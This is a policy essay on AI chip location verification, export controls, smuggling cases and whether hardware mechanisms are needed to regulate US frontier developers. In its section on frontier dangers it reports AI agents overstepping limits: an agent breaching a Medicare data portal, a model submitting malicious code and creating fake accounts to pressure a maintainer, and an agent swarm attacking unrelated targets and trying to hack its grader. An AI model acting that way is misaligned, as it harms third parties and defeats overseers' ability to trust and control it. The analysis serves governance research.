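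A Blackwell chip in an American data centre has the same security features as an exported one and can run the same agent. Nvidia offers the software free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, whether American or foreign. Lambda, an American cloud company, already uses it on its Blackwell and Hopper chips. The obligation to use it applies only to foreign companies.

An owner who never installs the agent sends no data through it, and one who has installed it can stop, so the software does not let Nvidia track every chip in the United States. *Usage*, a page in the software's manual, gives a command that removes the agent's credentials and ends its reports. It also shows that owners can type in the "compute zone" label by which the dashboard can group chips, so an entry reading "Kuala Lumpur" would not prove that a chip was there. An auditor has a reason to ask why a Malaysian neocloud that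 has to use the software stopped reporting, but not why an American owner did, because the American owner was never obliged to report.

The agent also reports how heavily chips are working, how much power they draw and how well the links between them are performing, none of which a location check needs. O'Gara and colleagues' proposals for classifying workloads rely on similar patterns, so a regulator could use the same data to look for large training runs. But the data would be weak evidence if a developer didn't cooperate. The agent runs on the owner's server, and the signatures Nvidia describes cover the firmware and configuration measurements, so a developer could probably falsify the usage figures.

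Nvidia turned the option into a requirement in only a year, for chips it had already designed. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, which was an intermediate step. Extending the requirement to American neoclouds would be technically simple, since some already run the software. Whether Nvidia would impose it on its largest American customers is a commercial question, and they have much more bargaining power than a neocloud in Malaysia.

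### Checks outside the chip

Audits and attestations are the easiest checks to confine to exported chips because they add nothing to any chip. For example, an inspector's visit to a data centre in Thailand creates no security risk for a data centre in Texas.

The main cost is labour. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner might substitute an AI-generated feed for the real one. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace failed chips (about nine a year for every 2,000 in one fleet they cite), so an occasional extra removal should not disrupt them much. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

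Fakes are a problem for inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that people connected with the server maker Super Micro had shipped machines to China and replaced them with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, and they call cryptographic proof from a powered-on chip a stronger test than a serial number. A rigorous audit might therefore depend on the same chip features as a remote check.

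No technical obstacle prevents the government from auditing American data centres as well, but it would need legal authority and either far more inspectors or a system of accredited private auditors, which does not yet exist. Extending attestations would cost even less, because the companies would count the chips themselves.

### A server that leaves the country illegally

Suppose a manufacturer imports Blackwell chips directly from Taiwan, builds them into a server in California and sells it to a Florida company that secretly plans to send it to China. Assume the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is in force and Nvidia's policy has not changed.

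1. **The sale in Florida.** This is a domestic transaction, so the buyer needs no export licence and the server needs no chip security mechanism. The seller knows who bought it and probably has the serial numbers, but BIS has no routine record of the sale. The seller would generally be liable for what happens next only if it knew about the buyer's plan, and ignoring warning signs would not be a defence.

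2. **The server's time in the United States.** The buyer can run the server or leave it in a warehouse. Nobody has to verify its location, and Nvidia receives no data unless the buyer chooses to install the agent.

3. **Departure for Thailand.** The export-only rule first applies here. The buyer now needs a licence, and the server should have a mechanism. A lawful exporter would also file the shipment's details electronically with the US government. The smuggler describes the server as something else or files nothing, so the regulator sees either a false record or none.

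4. **The journey.** A chip that is switched off cannot answer a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald list this as a limitation even for lawful exports, because delay-based checks begin only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network.

5. **Arrival in China.** Moving the server on from Thailand is a re-export and a second offence. The new owner starts it without the agent. No landmark challenges the chips, and nobody notices that they are not answering, because nobody expected them to.

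Investigators could use the seller's records to trace the server as far as Florida, but they would first need another reason to look for it.

A server lawfully exported to an enrolled data centre in Thailand and then smuggled to China would be easier to catch. The regulator would know its serial number, its owner and the location of its last response, and would notice when it stopped responding. An export-only system can therefore detect diversion after a declared export, but it can miss undeclared exports.

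### The enforcement case for registering domestic chips

In at least one case, prosecutors alleged that two men had set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). According to the prosecutors, 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

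Two larger cases in Gerut's account started in the United States but involved a declared foreign customer, so an export-only rule would have applied from the first shipment abroad. In one, prosecutors alleged that three men had tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, by inventing customers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the order. In the other, prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro of directing a $2.5 billion scheme through a sham company in Southeast Asia, and he has pleaded not guilty. Better export checks might have been enough to expose both schemes.

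The Tampa case shows why a government might still want a register of domestic chips. Sellers could report each chip's serial number, buyer and intended site, and owners could report resales and moves. A property company with hundreds of data-centre chips would stand out. If the chips failed a periodic check or an inspector found them missing, investigators would know which chips to look for and who last had them. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of ownership for exports and, ideally, re-exports, so the Florida server would appear in it only if its owner exported it openly.

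Someone who thought frontier training was perfectly safe could still accept this argument and support a register to stop chips reaching China. The register would not need to record what the chips were computing. Its designers would probably focus on the wrong companies for safety purposes, because smugglers are more likely to hide behind small, unfamiliar buyers than behind OpenAI or Google. An efficient anti-smuggling scheme might therefore ask the largest developers only for an annual inventory.

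The enforcement case for covering domestic chips will grow stronger as checks make it harder to divert chips from Malaysia or Thailand, because smugglers will have more reason to buy in the United States and conceal the first shipment. The evidence so far does not show how common this is. The 400 chips that allegedly went through Tampa are few compared with the servers in the Super Micro indictment. Domestic diversion would have to be much larger for enforcement alone to justify registering every American cluster.

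### Larger exports for more secure chips

Burga's proposal would use access to foreign markets to encourage chip designers to add security features. It builds on a framework for AI chip exports that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in the last days of the Biden administration, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The framework came with new licence exceptions, one of which let a company in a partly restricted country receive the equivalent of up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would cut this limit to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

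To earn the certificate, a designer would have to show that its chip either allowed regular location checks or became much less useful for activities such as training powerful models if misused or diverted. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and be costly to defeat. BIS would certify each chip model once, and the certificate would cover every identical chip. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so the government would now have to attach the same incentive to a different export rule.

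The extra sales could easily justify a location check. Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so a certificate would allow up to $37.5 million in additional unlicensed sales to a single customer each year. That is three times Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate of the cost of running the landmark network. Sellers also seem willing to respond to this incentive. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that it would adopt Nvidia's software if doing so helped get exports approved.

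Designers would then have a good reason to put the feature in every chip, since a single chip model would need only one certificate and owners could move it between countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to several compliance lines. Burga offers a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted some sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer storage that meets that standard. But domestic customers want encryption anyway, and few would ask for a chip that limits their own training.

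The incentive would therefore affect some features differently from others. Designers would probably include a location check in all their chips, because it is cheap, uses functions that advanced chips already have and does not slow them down. A throttle or a limit on linking chips together could cost more to develop and worry the American companies that buy the most chips. Designers might include it only in an export version or permanently disable it in chips sold at home. Burga prefers an incentive to a mandate for such features, because a mandate could force companies to adopt them before they are commercially viable. He considers a mandate reasonable for location checks.

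Even a feature built into every chip would not bind American owners unless a rule or contract required them to use it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that checks on exported chips may be among the first uses of hardware verification, which would give designers practice with technology that could later serve other purposes. Offering larger export allowances as an incentive would have the least effect on chips that a company designs solely for its own American data centres, since it doesn't plan to export them.

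## What checks on exported chips alone would do for safety

An export-only rule would leave American developers' domestic clusters alone. The safety argument against such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most severe risks from AI arise first in the most capable models.
2. US developers train those models, and first run them, mostly on clusters in the United States.
3. Checks on exported chips do not touch those clusters.
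4. Such checks therefore leave the largest source of risk unchanged.

This conclusion covers only direct effects. Checks on exported chips might still reduce risk indirectly, by keeping chips away from dangerous users or by giving American developers more time to be careful.

### Dangers at the frontier

The incidents of 2026 support the first premise best for one kind of danger, a model doing harm that nobody asked for. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code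 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was more alarmed by a third case, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

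Some of the concern is about unreleased models. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

A location check would have detected nothing in any of these cases, because a chip running a misbehaving agent replies as quickly as any other. It would also miss Amodei's botnet, since hijacked chips stay where they are. It can't reveal that a developer has built a new model, so it could not have alerted anyone to the systems that worry the staff. Records of what the agents did and a duty to report the Medicare breach promptly would have been far more useful.

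The first premise is weaker for deliberate misuse. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) notes that the top developers typically restrict access to hazardous models until they have proper guardrails. A somewhat weaker model without guardrails could be more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm. Misbehaviour also doesn't rise steadily with capability. When the UK institute replayed the scenario, it found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, although they more often said they were being tested. New dangers probably appear first in frontier models, but they may do the most damage later, when more people have the capability.

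### Where the world's AI computing capacity is

Recent data support the second premise. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, citing Epoch AI's data). China's share is higher, at about 18%, when measured by number of chips, because China relies more on weaker chips.

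Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share only partly overlaps with the 70-odd per cent located in the United States, since the five companies also own chips abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

The leading developers use a much smaller part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

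| Developer | Capacity in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at around 20 million as of May 2026, so the five developers used roughly a third of it.

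OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A rule that puts duties on a chip's owner would therefore often bind the cloud company rather than the developer. Oracle could truthfully attest that none of its chips had been moved without knowing what OpenAI was training on them.

The second premise could become less true. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, but calls that lead fragile because grid capacity is limited and permitting is slow. If developers respond by building more of their largest clusters in Norway or the Gulf, export-only rules will cover more frontier training.

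### How much an export-only rule would cover

Even if an export-only rule covered every AI chip outside the United States, it would reach only 28% of the capacity added since 2022. Without China, where American inspectors have little access and many of the chips are Chinese, the figure falls to 18%.

Coverage would start much lower, because the Chip Security Act's mandate most naturally applies to future shipments. If *a* is the share of new capacity that goes abroad and *g* is the factor by which world capacity grows each year, then one year after the rule takes effect the covered share of all capacity is

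covered share = a × (1 − 1/g)

Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continues and nobody retires any chips, chips less than a year old will make up about 70% of capacity after a year. If 22% of new capacity also keeps going abroad, as in the first half of 2026, the rule would then cover 0.22 × 0.70, or about 15% of world capacity. If capacity only doubled each year, the figure would be 11%. Both figures are upper limits because they include chips that China makes for itself.

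The share of frontier training done abroad needs a separate calculation based on assumptions. If the five developers spread their work across countries as everyone else outside China does, 20% of it would be abroad (18 divided by 90). The real figure is probably lower, since the largest known sites are all in the United States, so this calculation assumes 10%. Developers have more reason to put inference (running finished models for customers) near foreign users than to put training there. OpenAI divided its 2025 capacity about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. If the others did the same, and if 15% of inference and 5% of research were abroad, the overall figure would be 10%.

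| What is measured | Share an export-only rule could reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity added since 2022 | 28%, or 18% without China | Epoch AI's estimates |
| World capacity one year after the rule starts | About 15% at most | Assumes 3.3-fold growth and 22% of new capacity abroad |
| Five leading developers' total capacity | About 10% | Assumed |
| Their research and training capacity | About 5% | Assumed |

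On these assumptions, the rule would cover about 150,000 H100 equivalents of frontier research and training capacity out of 3 million, which is still enough for a very large training run. But if checks abroad became burdensome, a developer could move its most sensitive work to Texas, and the rule would then cover less than 5% of risky training. Even if the rule covered 20% of capacity instead of 5%, it would still miss most of it.

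The third premise is therefore correct about which chips the checks would cover, but the checks could still affect American clusters through the market. AI Frontiers points out that US developers have faced chip shortages and compete with foreign buyers for supplies. If better enforcement stopped some sales to smugglers, American companies might buy some of those chips and train larger models sooner. The extra chips would probably be few compared with the companies' existing orders, but they would slightly increase the risk that the critics worry about.

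### How well location checks catch smugglers

Any indirect benefit depends on whether the checks stop diversion. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location verification would improve enforcement by generating leads for investigators and imposing costs on smugglers, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also says that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

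CSET compared the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favoured the delay-based method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It judged that method more robust than other ways of locating chips, and than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. Inspections cost more as the number of chips grows, but the delay-based method scales well.

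The cost estimate is higher than some earlier ones, such as IAPS's estimate that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even at several times that price, the system would be cheap compared with the trade it is meant to police. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

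CSET recommends that a single body know where each chip should be and check that it is there, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that do the checking, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds doesn't meet this second recommendation if Nvidia itself runs the servers that check its customers.

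CSET would initially let each responsible company choose its method, then have BIS decide after a testing period whether to mandate particular methods. The Chip Security Act's definition is flexible enough to permit this. It would also permit Commerce to accept periodic attestations indefinitely, but CSET's finding that delay-based checks are more robust than inventory tools is a reason not to do so.

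A location check on exported chips would mainly detect smuggling rather than prevent it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an early signal would let BIS act faster and more selectively even if the check were not fully secure. But a chip may already be running in China by the time it misses a check. The benefit comes from refusing the same buyer another shipment, prosecuting people the authorities can reach, and making other smugglers more cautious.

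Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips. If they are right, the value of an export-only system depends heavily on how many of those shipments leave undeclared, like the server bought in Florida. They don't give a figure for undeclared shipments.

### Keeping dangerous capability from spreading

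The best safety case for export-only checks is that a large amount of computing power has already escaped control. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The median is slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of that year. The chips are scattered among many owners rather than held by one hidden frontier developer, but a programme that collected even a quarter of them would have an important resource that no regulator was watching.

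The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI draws on reports of shipments and on the resale market inside China, where journalists have interviewed traders and seen sale contracts and photographs of the chips. Some of the same chips probably appear in both. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia are still supplying restricted Nvidia chips.

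Nanos and colleagues put the amount higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Assuming the diverted chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

Reducing the flow of smuggled chips would leave fewer organisations able to train hazardous models and fewer able to run them in large numbers. AI Frontiers makes both points about lawful chip sales, and they apply more strongly to smuggled chips, because a smuggler's customers have already shown they are willing to evade controls. For some kinds of misuse, running models matters as much as training them. A group that downloads an openly released model needs no training cluster, but it needs many chips to run thousands of copies in a cyberattack.

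The benefit is much smaller against groups that need few chips. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that the export controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that they could work better against purchases of around a million. He thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000. A terrorist group running one openly available model would need far fewer, and it could rent them or buy them one at a time.

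Renting is the other large gap, because location checks don't detect people who use chips remotely. BIS (2026) issued its November rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's power. An H100 rates about 15,800, so only about 760 of them are needed to cross it. The rule also adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network.

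That rule does more than a location check to keep frontier-scale computing away from Chinese developers, because it applies to who uses the chips. But it is also an export rule, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Location checks also wouldn't prevent sales that the US government has approved. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, and Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these chips help Chinese companies make up their shortage of computing for frontier training in the short term.

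### What a longer lead would be worth

Checks on exported chips might give American developers more time, even if they did nothing to American clusters. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are level, neither can risk slowing down, because each fears that the other will take the lead. If the United States is two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its models safe. He argued that export controls lengthen the lead by slowing China down, so American developers don't have to go faster. He called this his best guess and acknowledged that it might be futile.

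Suppose enforcement cuts a rival's computing capacity by a factor of *r*, and the rival's capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year. The delay before it regains its former level, in years, is

t = ln(r) / ln(g)

The table applies this to three cases. The first assumes that location checks stop half of all smuggling into China. The second assumes they stop all of it, which would remove a third of China's computing capacity on Epoch AI's median estimate. The third comes from Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), which estimates that strict enforcement on smuggling and remote access, combined with an end to H200 sales, would double the US lead over China in computing capacity in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. This is roughly equivalent to halving China's capacity.

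The middle column assumes that China's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's. The right-hand column adds algorithmic progress. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, so effective capacity would grow about 13-fold a year if Chinese developers made the same gains.

| Cut in China's capacity | Delay from hardware growth alone | Delay with algorithmic progress |
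|---|---|---|
| One-sixth (checks stop half of smuggling) | 1.8 months | 0.8 months |
| One-third (checks stop all smuggling) | 4.1 months | 1.9 months |
| One-half (Rhodium Group's strict enforcement) | 7.0 months | 3.2 months |

These figures are rough. If China's capacity only doubled each year, stopping all smuggling would set China back seven months. But developers who lose smuggled chips may rent others or copy more from the outputs of American models, which would shorten the delay. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms have already weakened chip controls, citing the competitive models DeepSeek built on limited hardware.

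Location checks alone would therefore add about one to four months to the American lead. The extra time could matter a great deal if it came at the right moment, such as just after a developer had discovered a serious fault in its strongest model. But it is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment work. Most of the potential gain would come from the rules on remote access and lawful sales, which do not need a mechanism on the chip.

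### Whether restriction speeds up rival chipmaking

A lead of a few months would not justify the restrictions if they also helped China build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's progress towards self-reliance. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the broader worry that overly strict controls encourage competing technologies that may surpass America's.

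China's current output gives little reason to think this will happen soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. AI Frontiers reported in late 2025 that Huawei's plans did not include a chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

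There is also some evidence that Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway. Tang and Tran found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to have changed China's push to replace American technology. If selling chips does not weaken that push, withholding them may not strengthen it much. But this evidence concerns one recent policy change, and the decisions that created Huawei's AI chip business were made years ago, when the controls were tightening.

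The objection becomes stronger with time. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Rhodium Group's estimates suggest that China's own chip production may already matter by then. Under strict enforcement, the US lead in 2030 would be 17-fold if that production grew slowly, but only 5-fold if it grew quickly. If Chinese companies could rent from American cloud providers, the lead would be 5-fold with slow growth and 3-fold with fast growth. Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both cases, but China's production affects the lead at least as much as American policy does.

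Location checks add little to China's incentive to make its own chips, because they enforce restrictions that already exist and change only how many chips are smuggled. They would do more harm if tracking drove buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf to Huawei, but as of late 2025 Huawei was not exporting AI chips and could not meet demand at home. The longer-term problem for safety is that checks on American chips would not cover a cluster of Chinese ones.

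### Whether developers would spend the lead on caution

The lead-time argument has the unstated premise that American companies would use the extra time to be careful. They might instead use it to build more capable models, or keep competing with one another as hard as before.

Dario Amodei's recent proposals are the best evidence that at least one developer would slow down. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, whether or not its competitors did the same. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and combined this with "holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group connects the two, reasoning that if the technology is powerful enough to need speed limits, the United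 States can accept them only if China slows down too.

Even so, there are reasons for doubt. The United States already has about seven times as much capacity as China, and it had a large lead throughout the years when American companies were racing hardest. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. When Amodei explained why he had come to favour slowing down, he cited faster progress in AI and the OpenAI swarm's attacks, not a longer lead over China.

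Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies competing for customers and investors should be trusted to restrain themselves. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, but approving of a common limit is easier than being the first to accept one. Alex Amadori, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects that if a coalition of democracies took the lead, everyone would still have to cut corners.

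Anthropic treats the American lead in computing as an advantage that the country must not squander. The company has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a reason to ask what it would do with the time gained. Amodei qualified the six months in his example with a "maybe", and no export rule would require a developer to spend any of that time on safety.

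Competition among American companies is the harder problem, because a lead over China does not reduce it. If Anthropic paused for three months to fix a model, OpenAI or Google could overtake it while China remained just as far behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can cover all the American companies but not both the United States and China, which is a reason to think this problem can be solved. Checks on exported chips could lengthen the lead, and some supporters hope they will lead to checks at home, but only a domestic law could make American developers use that time for safety.

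## Whether a government needs chip mechanisms to regulate developers at home

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that regulates frontier developers without relying on chip mechanisms. These laws put duties on the company that trains a model, whether it owns or rents its chips. Checks on domestic chips would be worth having only if they let a regulator learn or stop something it couldn't under such laws.

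### Duties on the company

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | State power to regulate business |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State power to regulate business |
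| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | State power to regulate business |
| 2023 federal executive order | Revoked January 2025 | Reports on large training runs and large clusters | Defense Production Act |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California's law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

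The states didn't need permission from Congress to pass these laws, because they have a general power to regulate business and protect their residents. Congress could still override the laws.

The federal order asked for more technical information. It covered training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The cluster threshold equals roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president gather information from industries important to national defence. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order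 four months later. Better hardware would not have preserved the reporting duty, because it ended when a new president decided against it.

### What export law can reach inside the United States

BIS also administers export controls, but its proposed reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act. Export law would have been a poor fit. It covers shipments and transfers abroad, as well as releases of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals in the United States, which the regulations treat as exports. It also restricts some help that Americans give to foreign weapons and military-intelligence programmes. A company does none of these things simply by training a model on its own chips in Texas.

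In June 2026, however, a Commerce Department export order led to the shutdown of two American models at home. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* reports that on 12 June BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Four members of Congress then wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the action seemed able to restrict the use of advanced models "within the U.S.", according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions by 30 June, Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

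Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company by letter that it needs a licence because of the risk that an item might be put to foreign military-intelligence use.

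Both grounds are open to challenge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the order targeted the models themselves, not particular outputs. Sending an output to a user clearly releases it, but BIS has previously said that potential access alone does not count as a release.

Even if the order was lawful, it controlled who could use two models, not what Anthropic could compute. Its terms would have let American citizens at the company keep using Mythos 5 and training its successor. The same legal theory would not let Commerce meter or limit training in Texas, because the rule on releases to foreign nationals covers technology and source code, and a chip is neither.

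The episode also weakens the case for a kill switch on domestic chips. The government wanted access to two frontier models suspended, and it achieved this the same day by sending a letter.

### The case that hardware is redundant at home

A government has powers over a company on its own territory that it lacks over a data centre in Malaysia. With the right legislation, it can demand documents, send inspectors, question employees under oath, fine the company and prosecute executives who lie. American officials looking for a smuggled server in China can do none of this, so a signed reply from the chip is much more useful to them there than at home. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues for putting secure processors beside AI chips, but accepts that domestic regulation could rely on trusted intermediaries instead.

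Cloud companies are the obvious intermediaries because, for billing and fraud detection, they already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they use. A law could require them to report customers whose use looks like a frontier training run. Companies that own their chips keep similar records. Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security purposes, according to two sources quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

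Ansari's paper offers the most systematic comparison of these options. It sorts 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. Ansari then asks which would suit a country regulating developers within its own borders, and favours five:

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Providers share billing and operating data | Deployable now |
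| Customer identity checks | Providers establish who is renting large amounts of computing and why | Near-term |
| Workload classification | Software infers from power, network and usage data whether a job is AI training | Deployable now if the provider cooperates |
| Compute licensing | Developers must report large training runs or get permission for them | Deployable now for reporting, but enforcement through hardware needs research |
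| Workload attestation | A protected area of the chip proves facts about a computation without revealing the rest | Needs research |

Only attestation needs a security feature inside the chip, and Ansari reports that existing versions do not support work spread across many GPUs, so they cannot be used for frontier training. Ansari concludes that governments can regulate domestic developers with tools available today: cloud records, identity checks, workload classification, and providers' ability to cut customers off. The mechanisms that need the most research, such as tamper-resistant meters and off-switches, matter most for verifying treaties between countries that do not trust one another.

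The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, not an expert survey, and they are not entirely consistent. Ansari's discussion of the domestic case describes all five mechanisms as deployable or near-term, but the paper elsewhere puts attestation in the research category. Correcting this would strengthen the redundancy argument, because attestation, the only one of the five that depends on the chip, is not ready.

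Congress would have to pass a law to make American companies use a chip mechanism, and that law could instead require them to file reports and admit inspectors.

### Where ordinary oversight could fail

The main weakness of the redundancy argument is that regulators get so much of their information from the companies they regulate. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. A dishonest developer could understate the compute used in a training run or leave the run out.

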